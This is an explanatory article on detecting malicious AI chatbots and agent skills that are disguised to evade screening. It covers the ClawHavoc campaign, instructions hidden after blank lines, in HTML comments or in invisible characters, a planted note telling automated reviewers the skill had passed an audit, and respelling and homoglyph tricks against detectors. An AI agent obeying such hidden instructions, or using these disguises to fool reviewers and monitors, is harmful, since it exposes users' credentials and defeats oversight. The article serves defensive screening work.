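# Detecting malicious AI apps that are disguised to evade screening

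## AI apps and the tools that screen them

An AI app is a third-party package that directs a language model's behavior. The best-known kind is the custom chatbot, and a newer kind, the agent skill, gives an AI agent an extra ability, such as querying a database or drafting a weekly report. Developers publish both in online stores and marketplaces, and some use them to steal passwords, install malware or produce phishing emails. Store operators, and companies whose staff install AI apps, therefore check the packages with detectors, which label each app malicious or benign. A publisher can respond by disguising a malicious app, which means changing its spelling, characters, wording or packaging to alter the evidence available to the detector while keeping the payload (the part that does the harm) working. Makers of spam and computer viruses have used disguises for decades, but the payload of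 an AI app may be just a paragraph of English.

### What an AI app contains

Hou, Zhao and Wang, in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, describe a custom AI app as a specialised application built on a general-purpose language model and shaped by the developer's instructions, knowledge base and connections to outside services. They collected records of 786,036 apps from six stores, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe and Character.AI. A full record contains metadata, such as the author's name and a public description, and the instructions, which are plain text that sets the model's task and manner. Some apps also have knowledge files, which are documents the model can draw on, and some use a third-party service. The GPT Store requires a schema for each such service, listing the data it takes in.

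Most developers keep the instructions private. Hou and colleagues obtained them for 57,317 apps, about 7% of their collection, but had descriptions for more than 90%. Outsiders therefore often have to screen an app from its description alone, while the store operator has access to the whole app.

The instructions matter most because they serve as what Hou and colleagues call the app's "source code". Many apps in a store run on the same underlying model, and the instructions account for much of the difference between a recipe helper and a writer of phishing emails. Instructions are harder for a detector to check than actual code, because English has nothing comparable to the strict grammar that lets a tool parse a program and look for a forbidden command. A developer can ask for the same behaviour in many different ways, and a capable model will follow most of them.

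Agent skills can also include code. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines them as "organized folders of instructions, scripts, and resources" (quoted in Trend Micro's *AI Skills as an Emerging Attack Surface in Critical Sectors*). Much of the evidence on malicious skills concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, and comes from VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files with dozens of antivirus engines. According to VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), an OpenClaw skill is built around a file named SKILL.md, which contains some metadata and the instructions. Scripts and other resources are optional. The agent that loads the skill, called the host agent, reads SKILL.md when needed and follows its instructions.

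A host agent acts with the user's permissions. It can run shell commands, change files and send data over the network, so a malicious skill can reach nearly everything the user can. *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, describes a skill as a compound of code, data, configuration and metadata that can manipulate the agent and deceive the user. A skill's author can put the payload in the prose or in a script, or split it between the two.

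"Malicious" also means different things for custom apps and for skills. Most of the custom apps that Hou and colleagues flagged contained sexual, violent or profane material. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) lists skills that execute commands remotely, spread to further victims, persist on the machine, steal data, or change how the agent behaves in later sessions through added instructions. There is little reason to expect a detector tuned to the language of the flagged apps to recognise malicious skills, whose harmful instructions can read like ordinary technical documentation.

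### Four kinds of detector

Word lists and rules are the simplest detectors. A word list flags an app whose text contains a listed term, and a rule flags one that matches a pattern, such as a family of similar strings or a particular structure in a script. Both are fast and need little computation, and a reviewer can see exactly which term or pattern caused a flag. But neither accounts for context. The words "love", "fight" and "power" were among the most frequent matches for the word list of Hou and colleagues, and they also appear in many harmless apps.

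A trained classifier uses a statistical rule instead of a hand-written one. Its developer gathers apps that people have already labelled malicious or benign and turns each into numbers, for example by counting words or short runs of characters. A fitting procedure then finds the combination of these numbers that best separates the two groups. The classifier scores each new app and counts it as malicious if the score is above a threshold the developer chose. This lets a detector combine many weak signs, none of which would justify a flag alone. However, the classifier also learns coincidental patterns in its training set. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* found that attackers most often abused skills about cryptocurrency, and a classifier trained on such data could easily learn to treat every benign wallet tool as suspect.

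An LLM judge is a general language model that is given an app's contents and asked for a verdict. VirusTotal built one on Google's Gemini 3 Flash to examine skills. It reads SKILL.md first, then the scripts and resources, and summarises what the skill does rather than what it claims to do. Unlike a word list, a judge can distinguish an instruction to avoid violent content from a request to produce it. Its accuracy depends on its prompt, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) warns that simple prompts are not enough to capture the nuances of skill instructions. An attacker can also try to mislead the judge through the text it reads. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a skill whose author had added a closing note for automated reviewers, claiming that the skill had passed an audit.

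Classifiers and LLM judges are learned detectors, because their verdicts come from a trained model and not only from written rules. Like word lists, they usually work as scanners, which read the package without running it.

Dynamic analysis runs the app in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and assesses its behavior. For a chatbot, this can mean sending ordinary requests and examining the replies, as Hou and colleagues did. For a skill, it means recording which files the host agent opens, which programs it starts and where it sends data. The records still need interpreting. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026), which deals with ordinary Windows programs, describes a rule that flagged two system processes when an unexpected program had started them. The part covering one of those processes matched 19 of 43 clean files, and the engineers dropped it. Dynamic analysis is also slower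 than scanning, and it reveals nothing about a payload that doesn't run during the test.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Three measures describe how a detector performs. Recall is the share of malicious apps that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign apps that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious.

The difference between the last two causes a good deal of confusion, and a realistic example helps. According to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026), the security company ESET analysed nearly 900,000 skills and identified over 3,000 as malicious, or about one in 300. Take a collection of exactly that make-up and an imaginary detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%:

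| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Benign | 17,940 | 879,060 | 897,000 |
| Total | 20,790 | 879,210 | 900,000 |

Precision is 2,850 divided by 20,790, or just under 14%. About six of every seven flagged skills are harmless, although the detector makes the right call on 98% of the collection. In general, if *p* is the share of malicious apps in the collection, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

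precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When malicious apps are rare, the second term in the denominator dominates. In this example, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.3% to raise precision to one half with recall unchanged.

The same detector has much higher precision on a different collection. VirusTotal's October 2026 analysis covered 35,878 submitted skills, of which 6,637 (18.5%) were malicious. With that share, the formula gives a precision of about 92%. A precision figure therefore means little unless readers also know what share of the apps were malicious. Recall can only be measured on apps whose true labels are known, and in a live marketplace nobody can count the malicious apps that every tool missed.

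### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means altering an app at submission so that it passes a finished detector, without changing the detector itself. If the detector's word list contains "wallet", a publisher might write "wa11et" and rely on the app's model to treat it as the same word.

Poisoning attacks the detector earlier than evasion does, by corrupting its training data. An attacker who got enough mislabelled examples into a training set could cause a classifier to accept a whole family of malicious apps, even undisguised. This requires some influence over the training data, so the remedy is to control where that data comes from. Evasion requires only submitting an app, which anyone can do in an open marketplace.

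Security companies also use "poisoning" in a looser sense. PolySwarm's *The ClawHavoc Campaign* (2026) uses "supply chain poisoning" to describe attackers filling a marketplace with malicious skills, which need not involve any detector's training data. Neither word fits attackers who submit a harmless app and add the payload after it has gained users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that this happened on the skills.sh registry. A detector can't find a payload that hasn't been added yet, so the app has to be checked again later.

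### How evasion became a practical problem

In the 2025 revision of their app-store study, Hou and colleagues wrote that evasion cases had "not yet been widely observed". They had not designed their detector to withstand disguise, and they left special characters and misspellings for future work. This was reasonable at the time, because they had found thousands of apps with openly harmful instructions still listed in the stores, and publishers have little reason to disguise harmful apps if the stores list them anyway.

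Agent skills appeared in late 2025, and within months one marketplace listed more than 40,000 of them, most from the community and unvetted, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. The attackers behind a campaign known as ClawHavoc then planted over 300 malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. The skills' instructions presented downloading an information stealer as a routine setup step. The stealer collected browser credentials, keychain passwords, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines) and cryptocurrency wallets. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that a Koi Security audit of 1 February 2026 reviewed all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, found 341 malicious ones and tied 335 of them to ClawHavoc.

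Those skills not only fooled users but also exposed a gap in conventional screening. By February, VirusTotal had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics, including 314 from a single publisher. One of these posed as a finance tool. No antivirus engine flagged it, because the package contained almost no code and its instructions required the user to download and run a program from elsewhere. The LLM judge did detect it. The skill's author may never have thought about antivirus engines, but the effect was the same as if the skill had been disguised to evade them, and an attacker could learn from it that written instructions get past tools built to inspect code.

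Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely by source and date. Koi Security's audit found that 12% of skills on ClawHub were malicious, and Bitdefender found about 17% among the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first week of February. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub and skills.sh, or 1.9%, but found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the same skills. Careless code is much more common than deliberate malice, so a survey that counts both will report a much higher rate. In ESET's data, the malicious share fell from about 1% in March 2026 to about 0.3% in May, while the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The low end of this range is probably the better guide for a detector that screens everything on a large marketplace, and false positives do the most harm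 at that end.

ClawHub responded to the February findings by sending every new skill through VirusTotal's judge and other tools. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that the marketplace approves skills that the scan finds harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all active skills daily. Such screening removes the easy cases and gives the remaining attackers a reason to improve their disguises. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills on ClawHub that the screening had not blocked. That number is small, but it covers only what one team found. In a later campaign, attackers copied well-known skills and added a password stealer for Windows. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*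 reports that investigators counted 487 public repositories carrying the malware on 26 November 2026, and that a public directory listed one of the infected skills as having passed checks by three automated security services. Researchers have also got disguised skills past most of the scanners they tried in controlled tests.

VirusTotal's October count is the best available measure of how malicious skills in circulation are made. Of the 6,637 malicious skills, about 4,100 (62%) contained no malicious code, only plain-language instructions, so a scanner that inspects only code would find nothing malicious in them. Text was deliberately hidden in only 90 skills (1.4%). In 56 of these, the instruction came after a long run of blank lines, in 28 it was in a comment that web pages do not display, and in six it was hidden using invisible characters. Some of those six were demonstrations with harmless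 payloads.

VirusTotal calls these figures lower bounds because it counted a skill only when the flagged instruction was in the hidden part. The true share could also be higher because the 6,637 include only skills that VirusTotal's own tools recognised as malicious. Any skill whose disguise evaded those tools would be among the other 29,241.

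## Building a first detector and combining its verdicts

Measuring the effect of a disguise requires a detector that works on undisguised apps. Hou and colleagues built one for custom chatbots, and it is a useful first design because they published its parts, cut-offs and error rates. It checks each app separately with a word list and an LLM judge, then uses a rule to combine the two verdicts. The error rates appear only in the 2025 revision of the study, but the 2024 version gives the same counts of flagged apps.

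The main check covers the 57,317 apps whose instructions were available, which are far from a random sample. FlowGPT, a store where developers can make their instructions public, supplied 24,983 of them but makes up only 4% of the collection. The GPT Store does not show instructions, so the researchers had to extract them by prompting the apps, and it supplied 22,961, about 3% of its apps. On Character.AI, the researchers found apps by searching for terms from their own word list, which made harmful ones more likely to turn up.

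### The dictionary

The word list, ToxicDict, holds 31,783 entries in eight languages. Its 14 categories include hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, profanity, spam and gambling. Hou and colleagues began with terms from the stores' policies and from public lists of offensive words. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, propose further terms and translate the English and Chinese entries into the other languages. Starting from the policies makes the list reflect what the stores forbid, but also makes it very broad, with terms about politics and personal decisions as well as extremism.

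The program searches each app's description and instructions for every dictionary entry, using plain string matching and regular expressions (patterns that cover several forms of a word). The first version used a broad list and matched many neutral words. To reduce these matches, the researchers checked whether the most frequently matched words usually appeared with other dictionary terms. Those that usually appeared alone became candidates for a filtered-words list, whose entries the program ignores. The program flags an app if its instructions contain at least two of the remaining terms.

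The results are sensitive to that cut-off. Of the 23,985 apps that the dictionary flagged, 8,539 contained exactly two terms, so a cut-off of three would have removed more than a third of the flags. A developer could also have got any of those 8,539 apps past the dictionary by changing a single word. Hou and colleagues deliberately avoided complex rules for transforming the text, so the program compares words as typed and misses respelled ones.

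Requiring two terms doesn't solve the problem of context either. If a homework helper's instructions say to avoid "violent or explicit" content, they contain two matches. "Violent" was the most frequent match in the study, appearing in 7,581 apps, and "explicit" appeared in 6,695.

### The model

The LLM judge is Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta. Its prompt defines the 14 categories and gives examples for each tenth of a scale from 0 to 1. For every app, the model returns a score in each category, a reason, and any toxic words it found in the instructions. Those words only extend the dictionary. An app counts as malicious if its scores add up to 0.6 or more.

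Adding the scores can produce false positives, because small spurious scores accumulate. Three categories at 0.2 are enough for a flag, just as one at 0.6 is. Of the 23,505 apps that the model flagged, 8,310 had a total of no more than 1, out of a possible 14. Taking the highest single score instead would avoid the accumulation but miss apps that are mildly objectionable in several ways.

Hou and colleagues call the model "self-refining". When it returned no usable scores for an app, the program set the app aside as a hard case. The researchers picked ten hard cases at random, wrote scores and reasons for each by hand, and used these as feedback for the model. The program then retried the remaining hard cases up to three times each.

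This procedure repairs only failures that the program can recognise, such as an answer in the wrong format. If the model confidently gives a disguised app a well-formed score of 0.1, the app never becomes a hard case, so no person sees it and the model gets no feedback on it. A detector that has to cope with disguise would be better served by drawing some of the manual labels from low-scoring apps and from apps that the model and the dictionary classify differently.

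### Comparing the description with the instructions

A separate check uses Llama3-8B to find apps that misrepresent themselves. The model receives an app's description and instructions together and returns a consistency score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (fully aligned), with a reason. In the 2025 revision, 34.6% of 44,549 apps scored below 0.6. The 2024 version reported 35.31% of 42,892 apps. The revision added 1,657 apps from Character.AI and reported a false positive rate of about 7%.

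Most low scores suggest carelessness. Missing information and mismatched details were common reasons, and one app called "Book Summary" had only the word "hello" as its instructions. Still, 56.97% of the inconsistent apps contained harmful content, compared with 27.91% of all apps with instructions. That comparison somewhat overstates how well the check singles out harmful apps, because more than half of the 44,549 apps came from FlowGPT, where the detector flagged 54.28% of apps overall.

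The check does address one kind of disguise, a harmless description paired with harmful instructions. For example, FlowGPT listed an app described as "the most secure AI source" whose instructions contained code for spreading viruses. But a publisher can avoid a mismatch by disguising both texts the same way. The check also uses the same model as the toxicity scores, so wording that causes errors in one may well cause errors in the other, and the check shouldn't count as an independent third vote.

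Hou and colleagues also tried the app developer's reputation as a signal. Some developers display a web domain as their name, and security engines had marked 677 of these domains as malicious or suspicious. Only 106 of the 4,264 apps from those developers (2.49%) turned out to have malicious intent, and the researchers concluded that reputation alone is unreliable. This figure may understate the value of reputation, because nearly all the domains belonged to GPT Store developers. The researchers lacked the instructions of most GPT Store apps, so the detector had little chance of flagging those apps.

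### What counted as malicious

The dictionary or the model flagged 31,494 apps, more than half of those with instructions, and both flagged 15,996 of them. Hou and colleagues used the 15,996 as their final result. Sexual, violent and profane content dominates this group, and 13,562 of its apps came from FlowGPT.

FlowGPT allows adult content if the developer labels it. The detector found malicious intent in 77.86% of the 11,462 labelled apps with public instructions, or about 8,900 apps. If the same two-flag rule applied, these apps make up more than half of the final result. To the store operator, many of them were permitted apps with correct labels.

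Far fewer apps could help with cybercrime or disinformation. Hou and colleagues searched the 31,494 apps for 232 keywords related to such misuse, sent ordinary requests to the apps that matched, and found 616 that could effectively carry out at least one type of malicious behaviour. That is about 1% of the apps with instructions, compared with 28% under the broad definition.

Other studies of the GPT Store show how much the result can depend on the definition and the evidence used. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues) used LLM scoring followed by human review to look for apps that openly broke OpenAI's policies in their names, descriptions or suggested opening questions. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) sent test questions to romantic, cybersecurity and academic chatbots, had an LLM judge the replies, and counted an app as a violator if even one reply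 broke OpenAI's usage policy.

| Study | GPT Store apps judged | Evidence | Share in violation |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Shen and colleagues | 755,297 | Public listing | 0.27% |
| Hou and colleagues | 22,961 | Instructions | 3.19% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 782 | Replies to test questions | 58.7% |

The highest figure comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, whose judge was accurate, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.975 against human labels. However, they chose areas where violations were likely, and when they put their questions to the underlying models, they found that most violations originated in those models and that customisation tended to amplify them. A store that removed every app with a bad reply would mostly be punishing developers for the behaviour of the store's own model. A detector's builder needs to settle the definition of "malicious" before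 labelling any apps, because every error rate depends on it.

### How accurate the two parts were

Hou and colleagues sampled 374 results at random and found 92.51% of them correct. The sample appears to come from the apps that both parts had flagged. If so, the reported "accuracy" is precision and does not measure how many malicious apps the detector missed. The researchers also estimated each part's errors. The false negative rate is the share of malicious apps that a detector misses, so recall is 100% minus that rate.

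| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | 12.43% | 2.37% | 97.63% |
| Dictionary | 14.29% | 2.89% | 97.11% |

These rates cannot be exactly right for the whole collection. The two parts disagreed on 15,498 apps (31,494 minus 15,996), or 27.04% of the total, and whenever they disagree one of them is wrong. But at the published rates, the two parts together could be wrong on at most 12.43% + 14.29% = 26.72% of the collection, and only if every app were benign. If a third of the apps were malicious, the limit would be under 20%.

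The apps used to estimate the rates may have been easier to classify than the rest, or too few. Hou and colleagues give a margin of error of five percentage points, which is larger than either false negative rate. The true rates are probably worse than the published ones, so the calculations below are only illustrations.

The larger gap for screening is that the researchers tested no disguised apps, which the programme committee that accepted the paper listed among its concerns. The 92.51% figure therefore applies to apps whose publishers make no effort to avoid the detector.

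### Requiring both flags or accepting either

An operator can require both the model and the dictionary to flag an app, as Hou and colleagues did for their final result, or accept a flag from either one. We can work out what each rule achieves by assuming that their errors are independent. Among malicious apps, a miss by the model then does not change the chance of a miss by the dictionary. Among benign apps, the same is true of false alarms.

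Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the recall of the two parts, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ for their false positive rates. If both must flag an app, the rates multiply:

recall = *r*₁*r*₂ = 0.9763 × 0.9711 ≈ 94.8%

false positive rate = *f*₁*f*₂ = 0.1243 × 0.1429 ≈ 1.8%

If either flag is enough, an app passes only when both parts pass it:

recall = 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) ≈ 99.9%

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) ≈ 24.9%

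On these numbers, requiring agreement looks clearly better, because it removes more than 90% of the false alarms while lowering recall by about five points.

Suppose publishers disguise their apps by respelling words that are in the dictionary, which cuts the dictionary's recall to 10% but doesn't affect the model. Requiring both flags then lowers recall to 0.9763 × 0.10, or about 9.8%, while accepting either flag keeps it near 97.9%. The table shows the results for a hypothetical store with 100,000 apps, of which 1% are malicious. The last column assumes that every malicious app uses this disguise.

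| Rule | Malicious apps flagged, of 1,000 | Benign apps flagged, of 99,000 | Precision | Malicious apps flagged after disguise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dictionary alone | 971 | 14,147 | 6% | 100 |
| Model alone | 976 | 12,306 | 7% | 976 |
| Both must flag | 948 | 1,758 | 35% | 98 |
| Either may flag | 999 | 24,695 | 4% | 979 |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per flagged app, the stricter rule takes about 225 hours of work and the looser one about 2,140, so an operator with a small team will be drawn to the stricter rule, which requires the dictionary and the model to agree. But under that rule, a publisher can evade detection by fooling the dictionary alone. The number of malicious apps that get through would then rise from 52 to 902, while the number of flags would fall only from about 2,700 to about 1,850, because most flags are false alarms on benign apps that nobody has disguised.

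### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

The two parts are probably not independent, because they use the same 14 categories and check the same instructions, and the model's findings feed into the dictionary. Both can easily flag a benign app, such as a writing aid for crime novels or a moderation assistant whose instructions list the words it should remove.

Correlated false alarms would most weaken the rule that looked best, which requires both parts to flag an app. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.3, both would flag about 5.2% of benign apps instead of 1.8%. Precision would then drop from 35% to about 15% if 1% of apps were malicious. In the worst case, the dictionary would also flag every benign app that the model flags. The false positive rate would then be 12.43%, and requiring agreement would have almost no benefit over using the model alone.

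The assumption that a disguise leaves the model unaffected is also optimistic. If the same respelling cut the model's recall to 60%, accepting either flag would catch about 64% of the malicious apps, and requiring both would catch 6%.

Some of this argument holds even if the detector's two parts are not independent. If both parts must flag an app, recall can't be higher than the weaker part's, and if one flag is enough, it can't be lower than the stronger part's. A disguise that evades one part therefore evades the rule that requires both flags, whatever the other part does.

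Prevalence affects the two rules very differently than disguise does. If a third of the apps are malicious, which is roughly what the published error rates imply for the apps of Hou and colleagues, precision would be about 96% when both flags are required and 67% when either is enough. Either would be tolerable. At the 0.27% prevalence that Shen and colleagues found in the GPT Store, precision would be about 13% and 1%. Across their 755,297 apps, accepting either flag would produce nearly 190,000 false alarms. Their definition of a violation is narrower, so the error rates would not carry over exactly, but no plausible correction would reduce the false alarms to a reviewable number. Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier manual review that found eight misused apps among 1,000. At that prevalence, a sample of 1,000 is far too small to measure recall reliably, so a builder needs to collect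 malicious test apps separately.

### Using disagreement

An operator can prioritize apps by which flags they receive. Apps with two flags can go to the front of the queue, or stay unpublished until someone has looked at them. Apps that only the model flagged can form a second queue. Before the disguise, this second queue in the imaginary store would hold about 10,500 benign apps and 28 malicious ones, too few to justify reviewing the whole queue. After the disguise, about 880 more malicious apps would move into it, raising its malicious share from 0.3% to nearly 8%.

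A modest amount of regular sampling would detect that shift. In a random sample of 300 apps from the second queue, reviewers would expect to find about one malicious app before the disguise and about 23 after it. The increase would warn the operator that the dictionary was failing, and the operator could then review the whole queue for as long as the problem lasted. Reviewers should also sample the apps that only the dictionary flagged, because malicious apps that fool only the model end up there. They need to sample apps with no flag too, since a disguise that fools both the model and the dictionary would not show up in either group.

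Any later step that can clear an app also changes the rule for combining verdicts. For their test of malicious behaviour, Hou and colleagues started from the 31,494 apps with at least one flag, which was right for keeping recall high. But they then tested only those that contained one of the 232 keywords, which in effect made a word match compulsory again. A respelled app that the model had caught and the dictionary had missed could have dropped out at this point.

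## How spelling, characters and hidden content change a verdict

A respelled word can get past a dictionary without changing a language model's verdict, because the two tools convert the text into different representations before classifying it. The host agent, or the model behind a custom chatbot, also converts the text in its own way. A disguise works when it changes the detector's representation of the app enough to alter the verdict but keeps the host's representation close enough to the original for the payload to run.

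### Evasion as a search

Call the malicious app *x* and the detector *D*. Write *T*(*x*) for the set of versions that the attacker is able to make, such as every version with up to five changed characters, and *B*(*x*) for what the app does when the host runs it. If *D* labels *x* malicious, the attacker needs a version *x*′ for which

*x*′ is in *T*(*x*), *D*(*x*′) = benign, and *B*(*x*′) = *B*(*x*).

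The last condition rules out simply deleting the payload. It can't hold exactly, because a language model may respond differently each time it runs the same app. In practice, the harm only has to happen often enough for the attacker's purposes. An attacker who publishes to thousands of users may be content with a disguise that works in one run out of three.

For a learned detector with score *s*(*x*) and threshold *t*, evasion is possible exactly when

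min *s*(*x*′) < *t*,

where the minimum runs over all versions in *T*(*x*) that keep the behaviour. Enlarging *T*(*x*) can only lower this minimum, so a test that allows nothing but misspellings will flatter a detector whose real opponents can also reword the text. Apps that score just above the threshold are the easiest to disguise, like those in Hou and colleagues' study with exactly two dictionary terms.

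Early studies of text classifiers had no app whose behaviour could be checked, so they restricted changes to the text instead. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) required the altered text to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate language model. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) limited the number of edited characters. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) allowed only changes that a reader would not notice on the screen.

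All three conditions protect the text for a human reader, but a malicious AI app has to work for a model. Boucher and colleagues studied four kinds of change, two of which show the difference. One uses control characters to display text in a different order from the one in which it is stored, so that an account number stored as 4321 appears as 1234. The other stores extra characters followed by backspaces, which remove them from the display. A person sees nothing wrong in either case. But the host model receives the stored text, as the detector does, so these changes are as likely to damage the payload as to hide it. They matter more for deceiving a human reviewer. A payload can also look like gibberish to a person and still work, if the host model can interpret it.

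### One word in four forms

A spam filter might check the phrase "claim your lottery prize" by searching for the string "lottery" or by using a classifier. Before a modern classifier can process text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with a number, so the classifier receives only numbers. Common words are usually a single piece, and rare ones are several.

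Suppose the classifier gives each piece a weight, adds the weights to a starting value of −2.5, and converts the total *s* into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^−*s*). The weights are 2.5 for "lottery", 1.2 for "prize", 0.8 for "claim", 0.1 for "lot" and zero for everything else. The filter flags anything at 50% or more. The weights and the cuts between pieces are invented, and real tokenisers differ in where they cut.

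| Form of the word | Characters stored | String search | Pieces | Probability of spam |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Plain: "lottery" | 7 | Match | lottery | 88% |
| Misspelled: "lotery" | 6 | No match | lot, ery | 40% |
| Lookalike: a Cyrillic "о" for the Latin "o" | 7 | No match | l, Cyrillic о, tt, ery | 38% |
| Invisible: a zero-width space after "lot" | 8 | No match | lot, unknown, tery | 40% |

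The string search fails on all three altered forms because a computer compares character codes, not shapes. The Latin "o" has the code U+006F, while the Cyrillic letter that looks the same in most fonts has the code U+043E. The zero-width space is stored as a character but is invisible on the screen.

The classifier fails for a related reason. It gives 2.5 points to the piece "lottery", so those points are lost when the tokeniser produces other pieces instead. The remaining words score too low for a flag.

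Adding the altered forms to the word list is impractical because there are too many of them. Deleting, replacing or inserting one letter of "lottery", or swapping two neighbouring letters, gives 387 different strings, not counting lookalike characters or second edits. Gao and colleagues point out that there are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings, while a typical dictionary holds no more than 50,000 words. Undoing the changes before the check, by normalisation or spelling correction, is more promising.

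How a change to the text affects a classifier depends on the classifier's tokeniser. Older tokenisers worked with whole words and mapped every word outside their list to a single "unknown" entry. Newer ones split unlisted words into fragments, and some can represent any character by its bytes, so they need no unknown entry. A disguised word still produces an unfamiliar combination of fragments. A tokeniser may also discard invisible characters, which makes the last row of the table identical to the first. Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters had no effect on three of the models they tested, including IBM's classifier for toxic comments. They suspected that the tokenisers ignored these characters or that the training data had contained them.

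### Why a language model may still read the word

A large language model also receives the word in pieces, but it can use the surrounding words, and its training text contained many misspellings. Few words fit between "claim your" and "prize", and only one or two of them resemble "lot" followed by "ery". The classifier in the example only adds up weights, so it can't connect the pieces to the intended word.

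Lookalike characters often fail against such models for the same reason. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of exam questions altered to resist cheating, reports that most popular models recognise a lookalike and restore the original character. It also reports some substitutes that people could read easily but the models could not, including one for the digit 7. Context probably helps less with digits, because another digit would often fit just as well.

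Misspelling has limited power to hide a prose payload from an LLM judge. The host model has to interpret the payload correctly for it to work, and a judge of similar ability that reads the same text should be able to interpret it too. This is less certain if the judge is much smaller than the host. A store that screens with an 8-billion-parameter model, as Hou and colleagues did, could miss wording that a stronger host model decodes easily.

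Attackers have less freedom to change characters in scripts, because a command with a lookalike letter in its name will normally fail to run. But they can write the same operation in many other valid ways, so a rule that looks for one exact command is still easy to avoid.

### What the early experiments measured

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers established the basic results on character changes, using classifiers for news, film reviews, spam and abuse. In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues attacked a neural network that sorted news stories into four topics. They had full access to the network, so they could calculate which single-character change would increase its error most. In a story about Soweto's 100th birthday, they changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, and the label changed from World (57% confidence) to Science and Technology (95%).

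The attack succeeded on 98% of stories. At the ordinary confidence level of 50%, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy in sorting the stories fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

In this experiment, changing one letter could move a word a long way in the network's internal representation, even though the network processed letters rather than whole words. For example, "loral", altered from "local", lay closer to "moral" than to the original word.

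Ebrahimi and colleagues had far less success with changes to whole words. In a test on a classifier of film reviews, they allowed only one or two substitutions per review, and each substitute had to have a similar meaning and be the same part of speech. They fooled the classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had originally got right. This shows that swapping in a few synonyms is a much weaker disguise than misspelling, but because the limits were so strict, it doesn't show that rewording is harmless.

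DeepWordBug, a method by Gao and colleagues, needed only the classifier's scores, not full access to the model. It used the scores to estimate each word's importance and then misspelled the most important words, with up to 30 edits per text. On the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, this lowered a word-based network's accuracy from 96.4% to 25.8%, while misspelling random words lowered it only to 67.8%. The accuracy of a character-based network fell less, from 95.6% to 75.4%. Across all eight datasets, the strongest version of the attack removed 68% of the word-based network's accuracy and 48% of the character-based network's.

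Accuracy is an awkward measure for screening because it covers both ordinary emails altered to look like spam and spam altered to look ordinary. Only the second kind of change would help someone get a malicious app into a store. The comparison with random misspellings is more useful. A detector will do much better when a developer tests it by scattering typos through a few apps than when a determined publisher chooses misspellings to evade it.

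Li and colleagues also found that changing selected words works better than changing random ones. Changing 10% of the words at random fooled their own classifiers less than 3% of the time. When they chose the words by their effect on the score, they fooled ten sentiment-analysis systems, most of them commercial services, on 66% to 100% of film reviews from one large collection. Amazon's and Microsoft's services failed on every review, after changes to an average of 1.2% and 5.7% of the words respectively. Human readers still recognised 94.9% of the altered texts correctly. The companies said they would fix the problem, so these figures are not a guide to how the services perform today.

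Boucher and colleagues then tested changes that readers cannot see. They made up to five in each of 250 toxic sentences and ran the sentences through IBM's classifier. Lookalike characters, reorderings and deletions each made its performance much worse, by up to 75%. In one of their examples, a classifier's toxicity score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the text looked the same.

The study also tested whether an attacker needs the model's probabilities. Against a system that judges whether one sentence follows from another, attacks with five changes succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with the probabilities and 79.6% with only the final label. A store therefore gains little by hiding its detector's scores from publishers if they can submit versions repeatedly and see the verdict.

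Limiting submissions doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a disguise that fools one detector often fools others. Gao and colleagues altered texts to fool one network, then tested them on other networks trained for the same task. The accuracy of those networks fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. An attacker with a similar detector could therefore use it to develop most of the disguise and submit only the finished version.

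### Recent detectors

Such disguises are common outside laboratories. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) contains 5,002 texts that got past moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The writers used similar-sounding words, split characters, inserted symbols and coded expressions, mainly to advertise, defraud, insult or spam. Because the set includes only texts that escaped moderation, we can't use it to estimate what share of disguised texts gets through.

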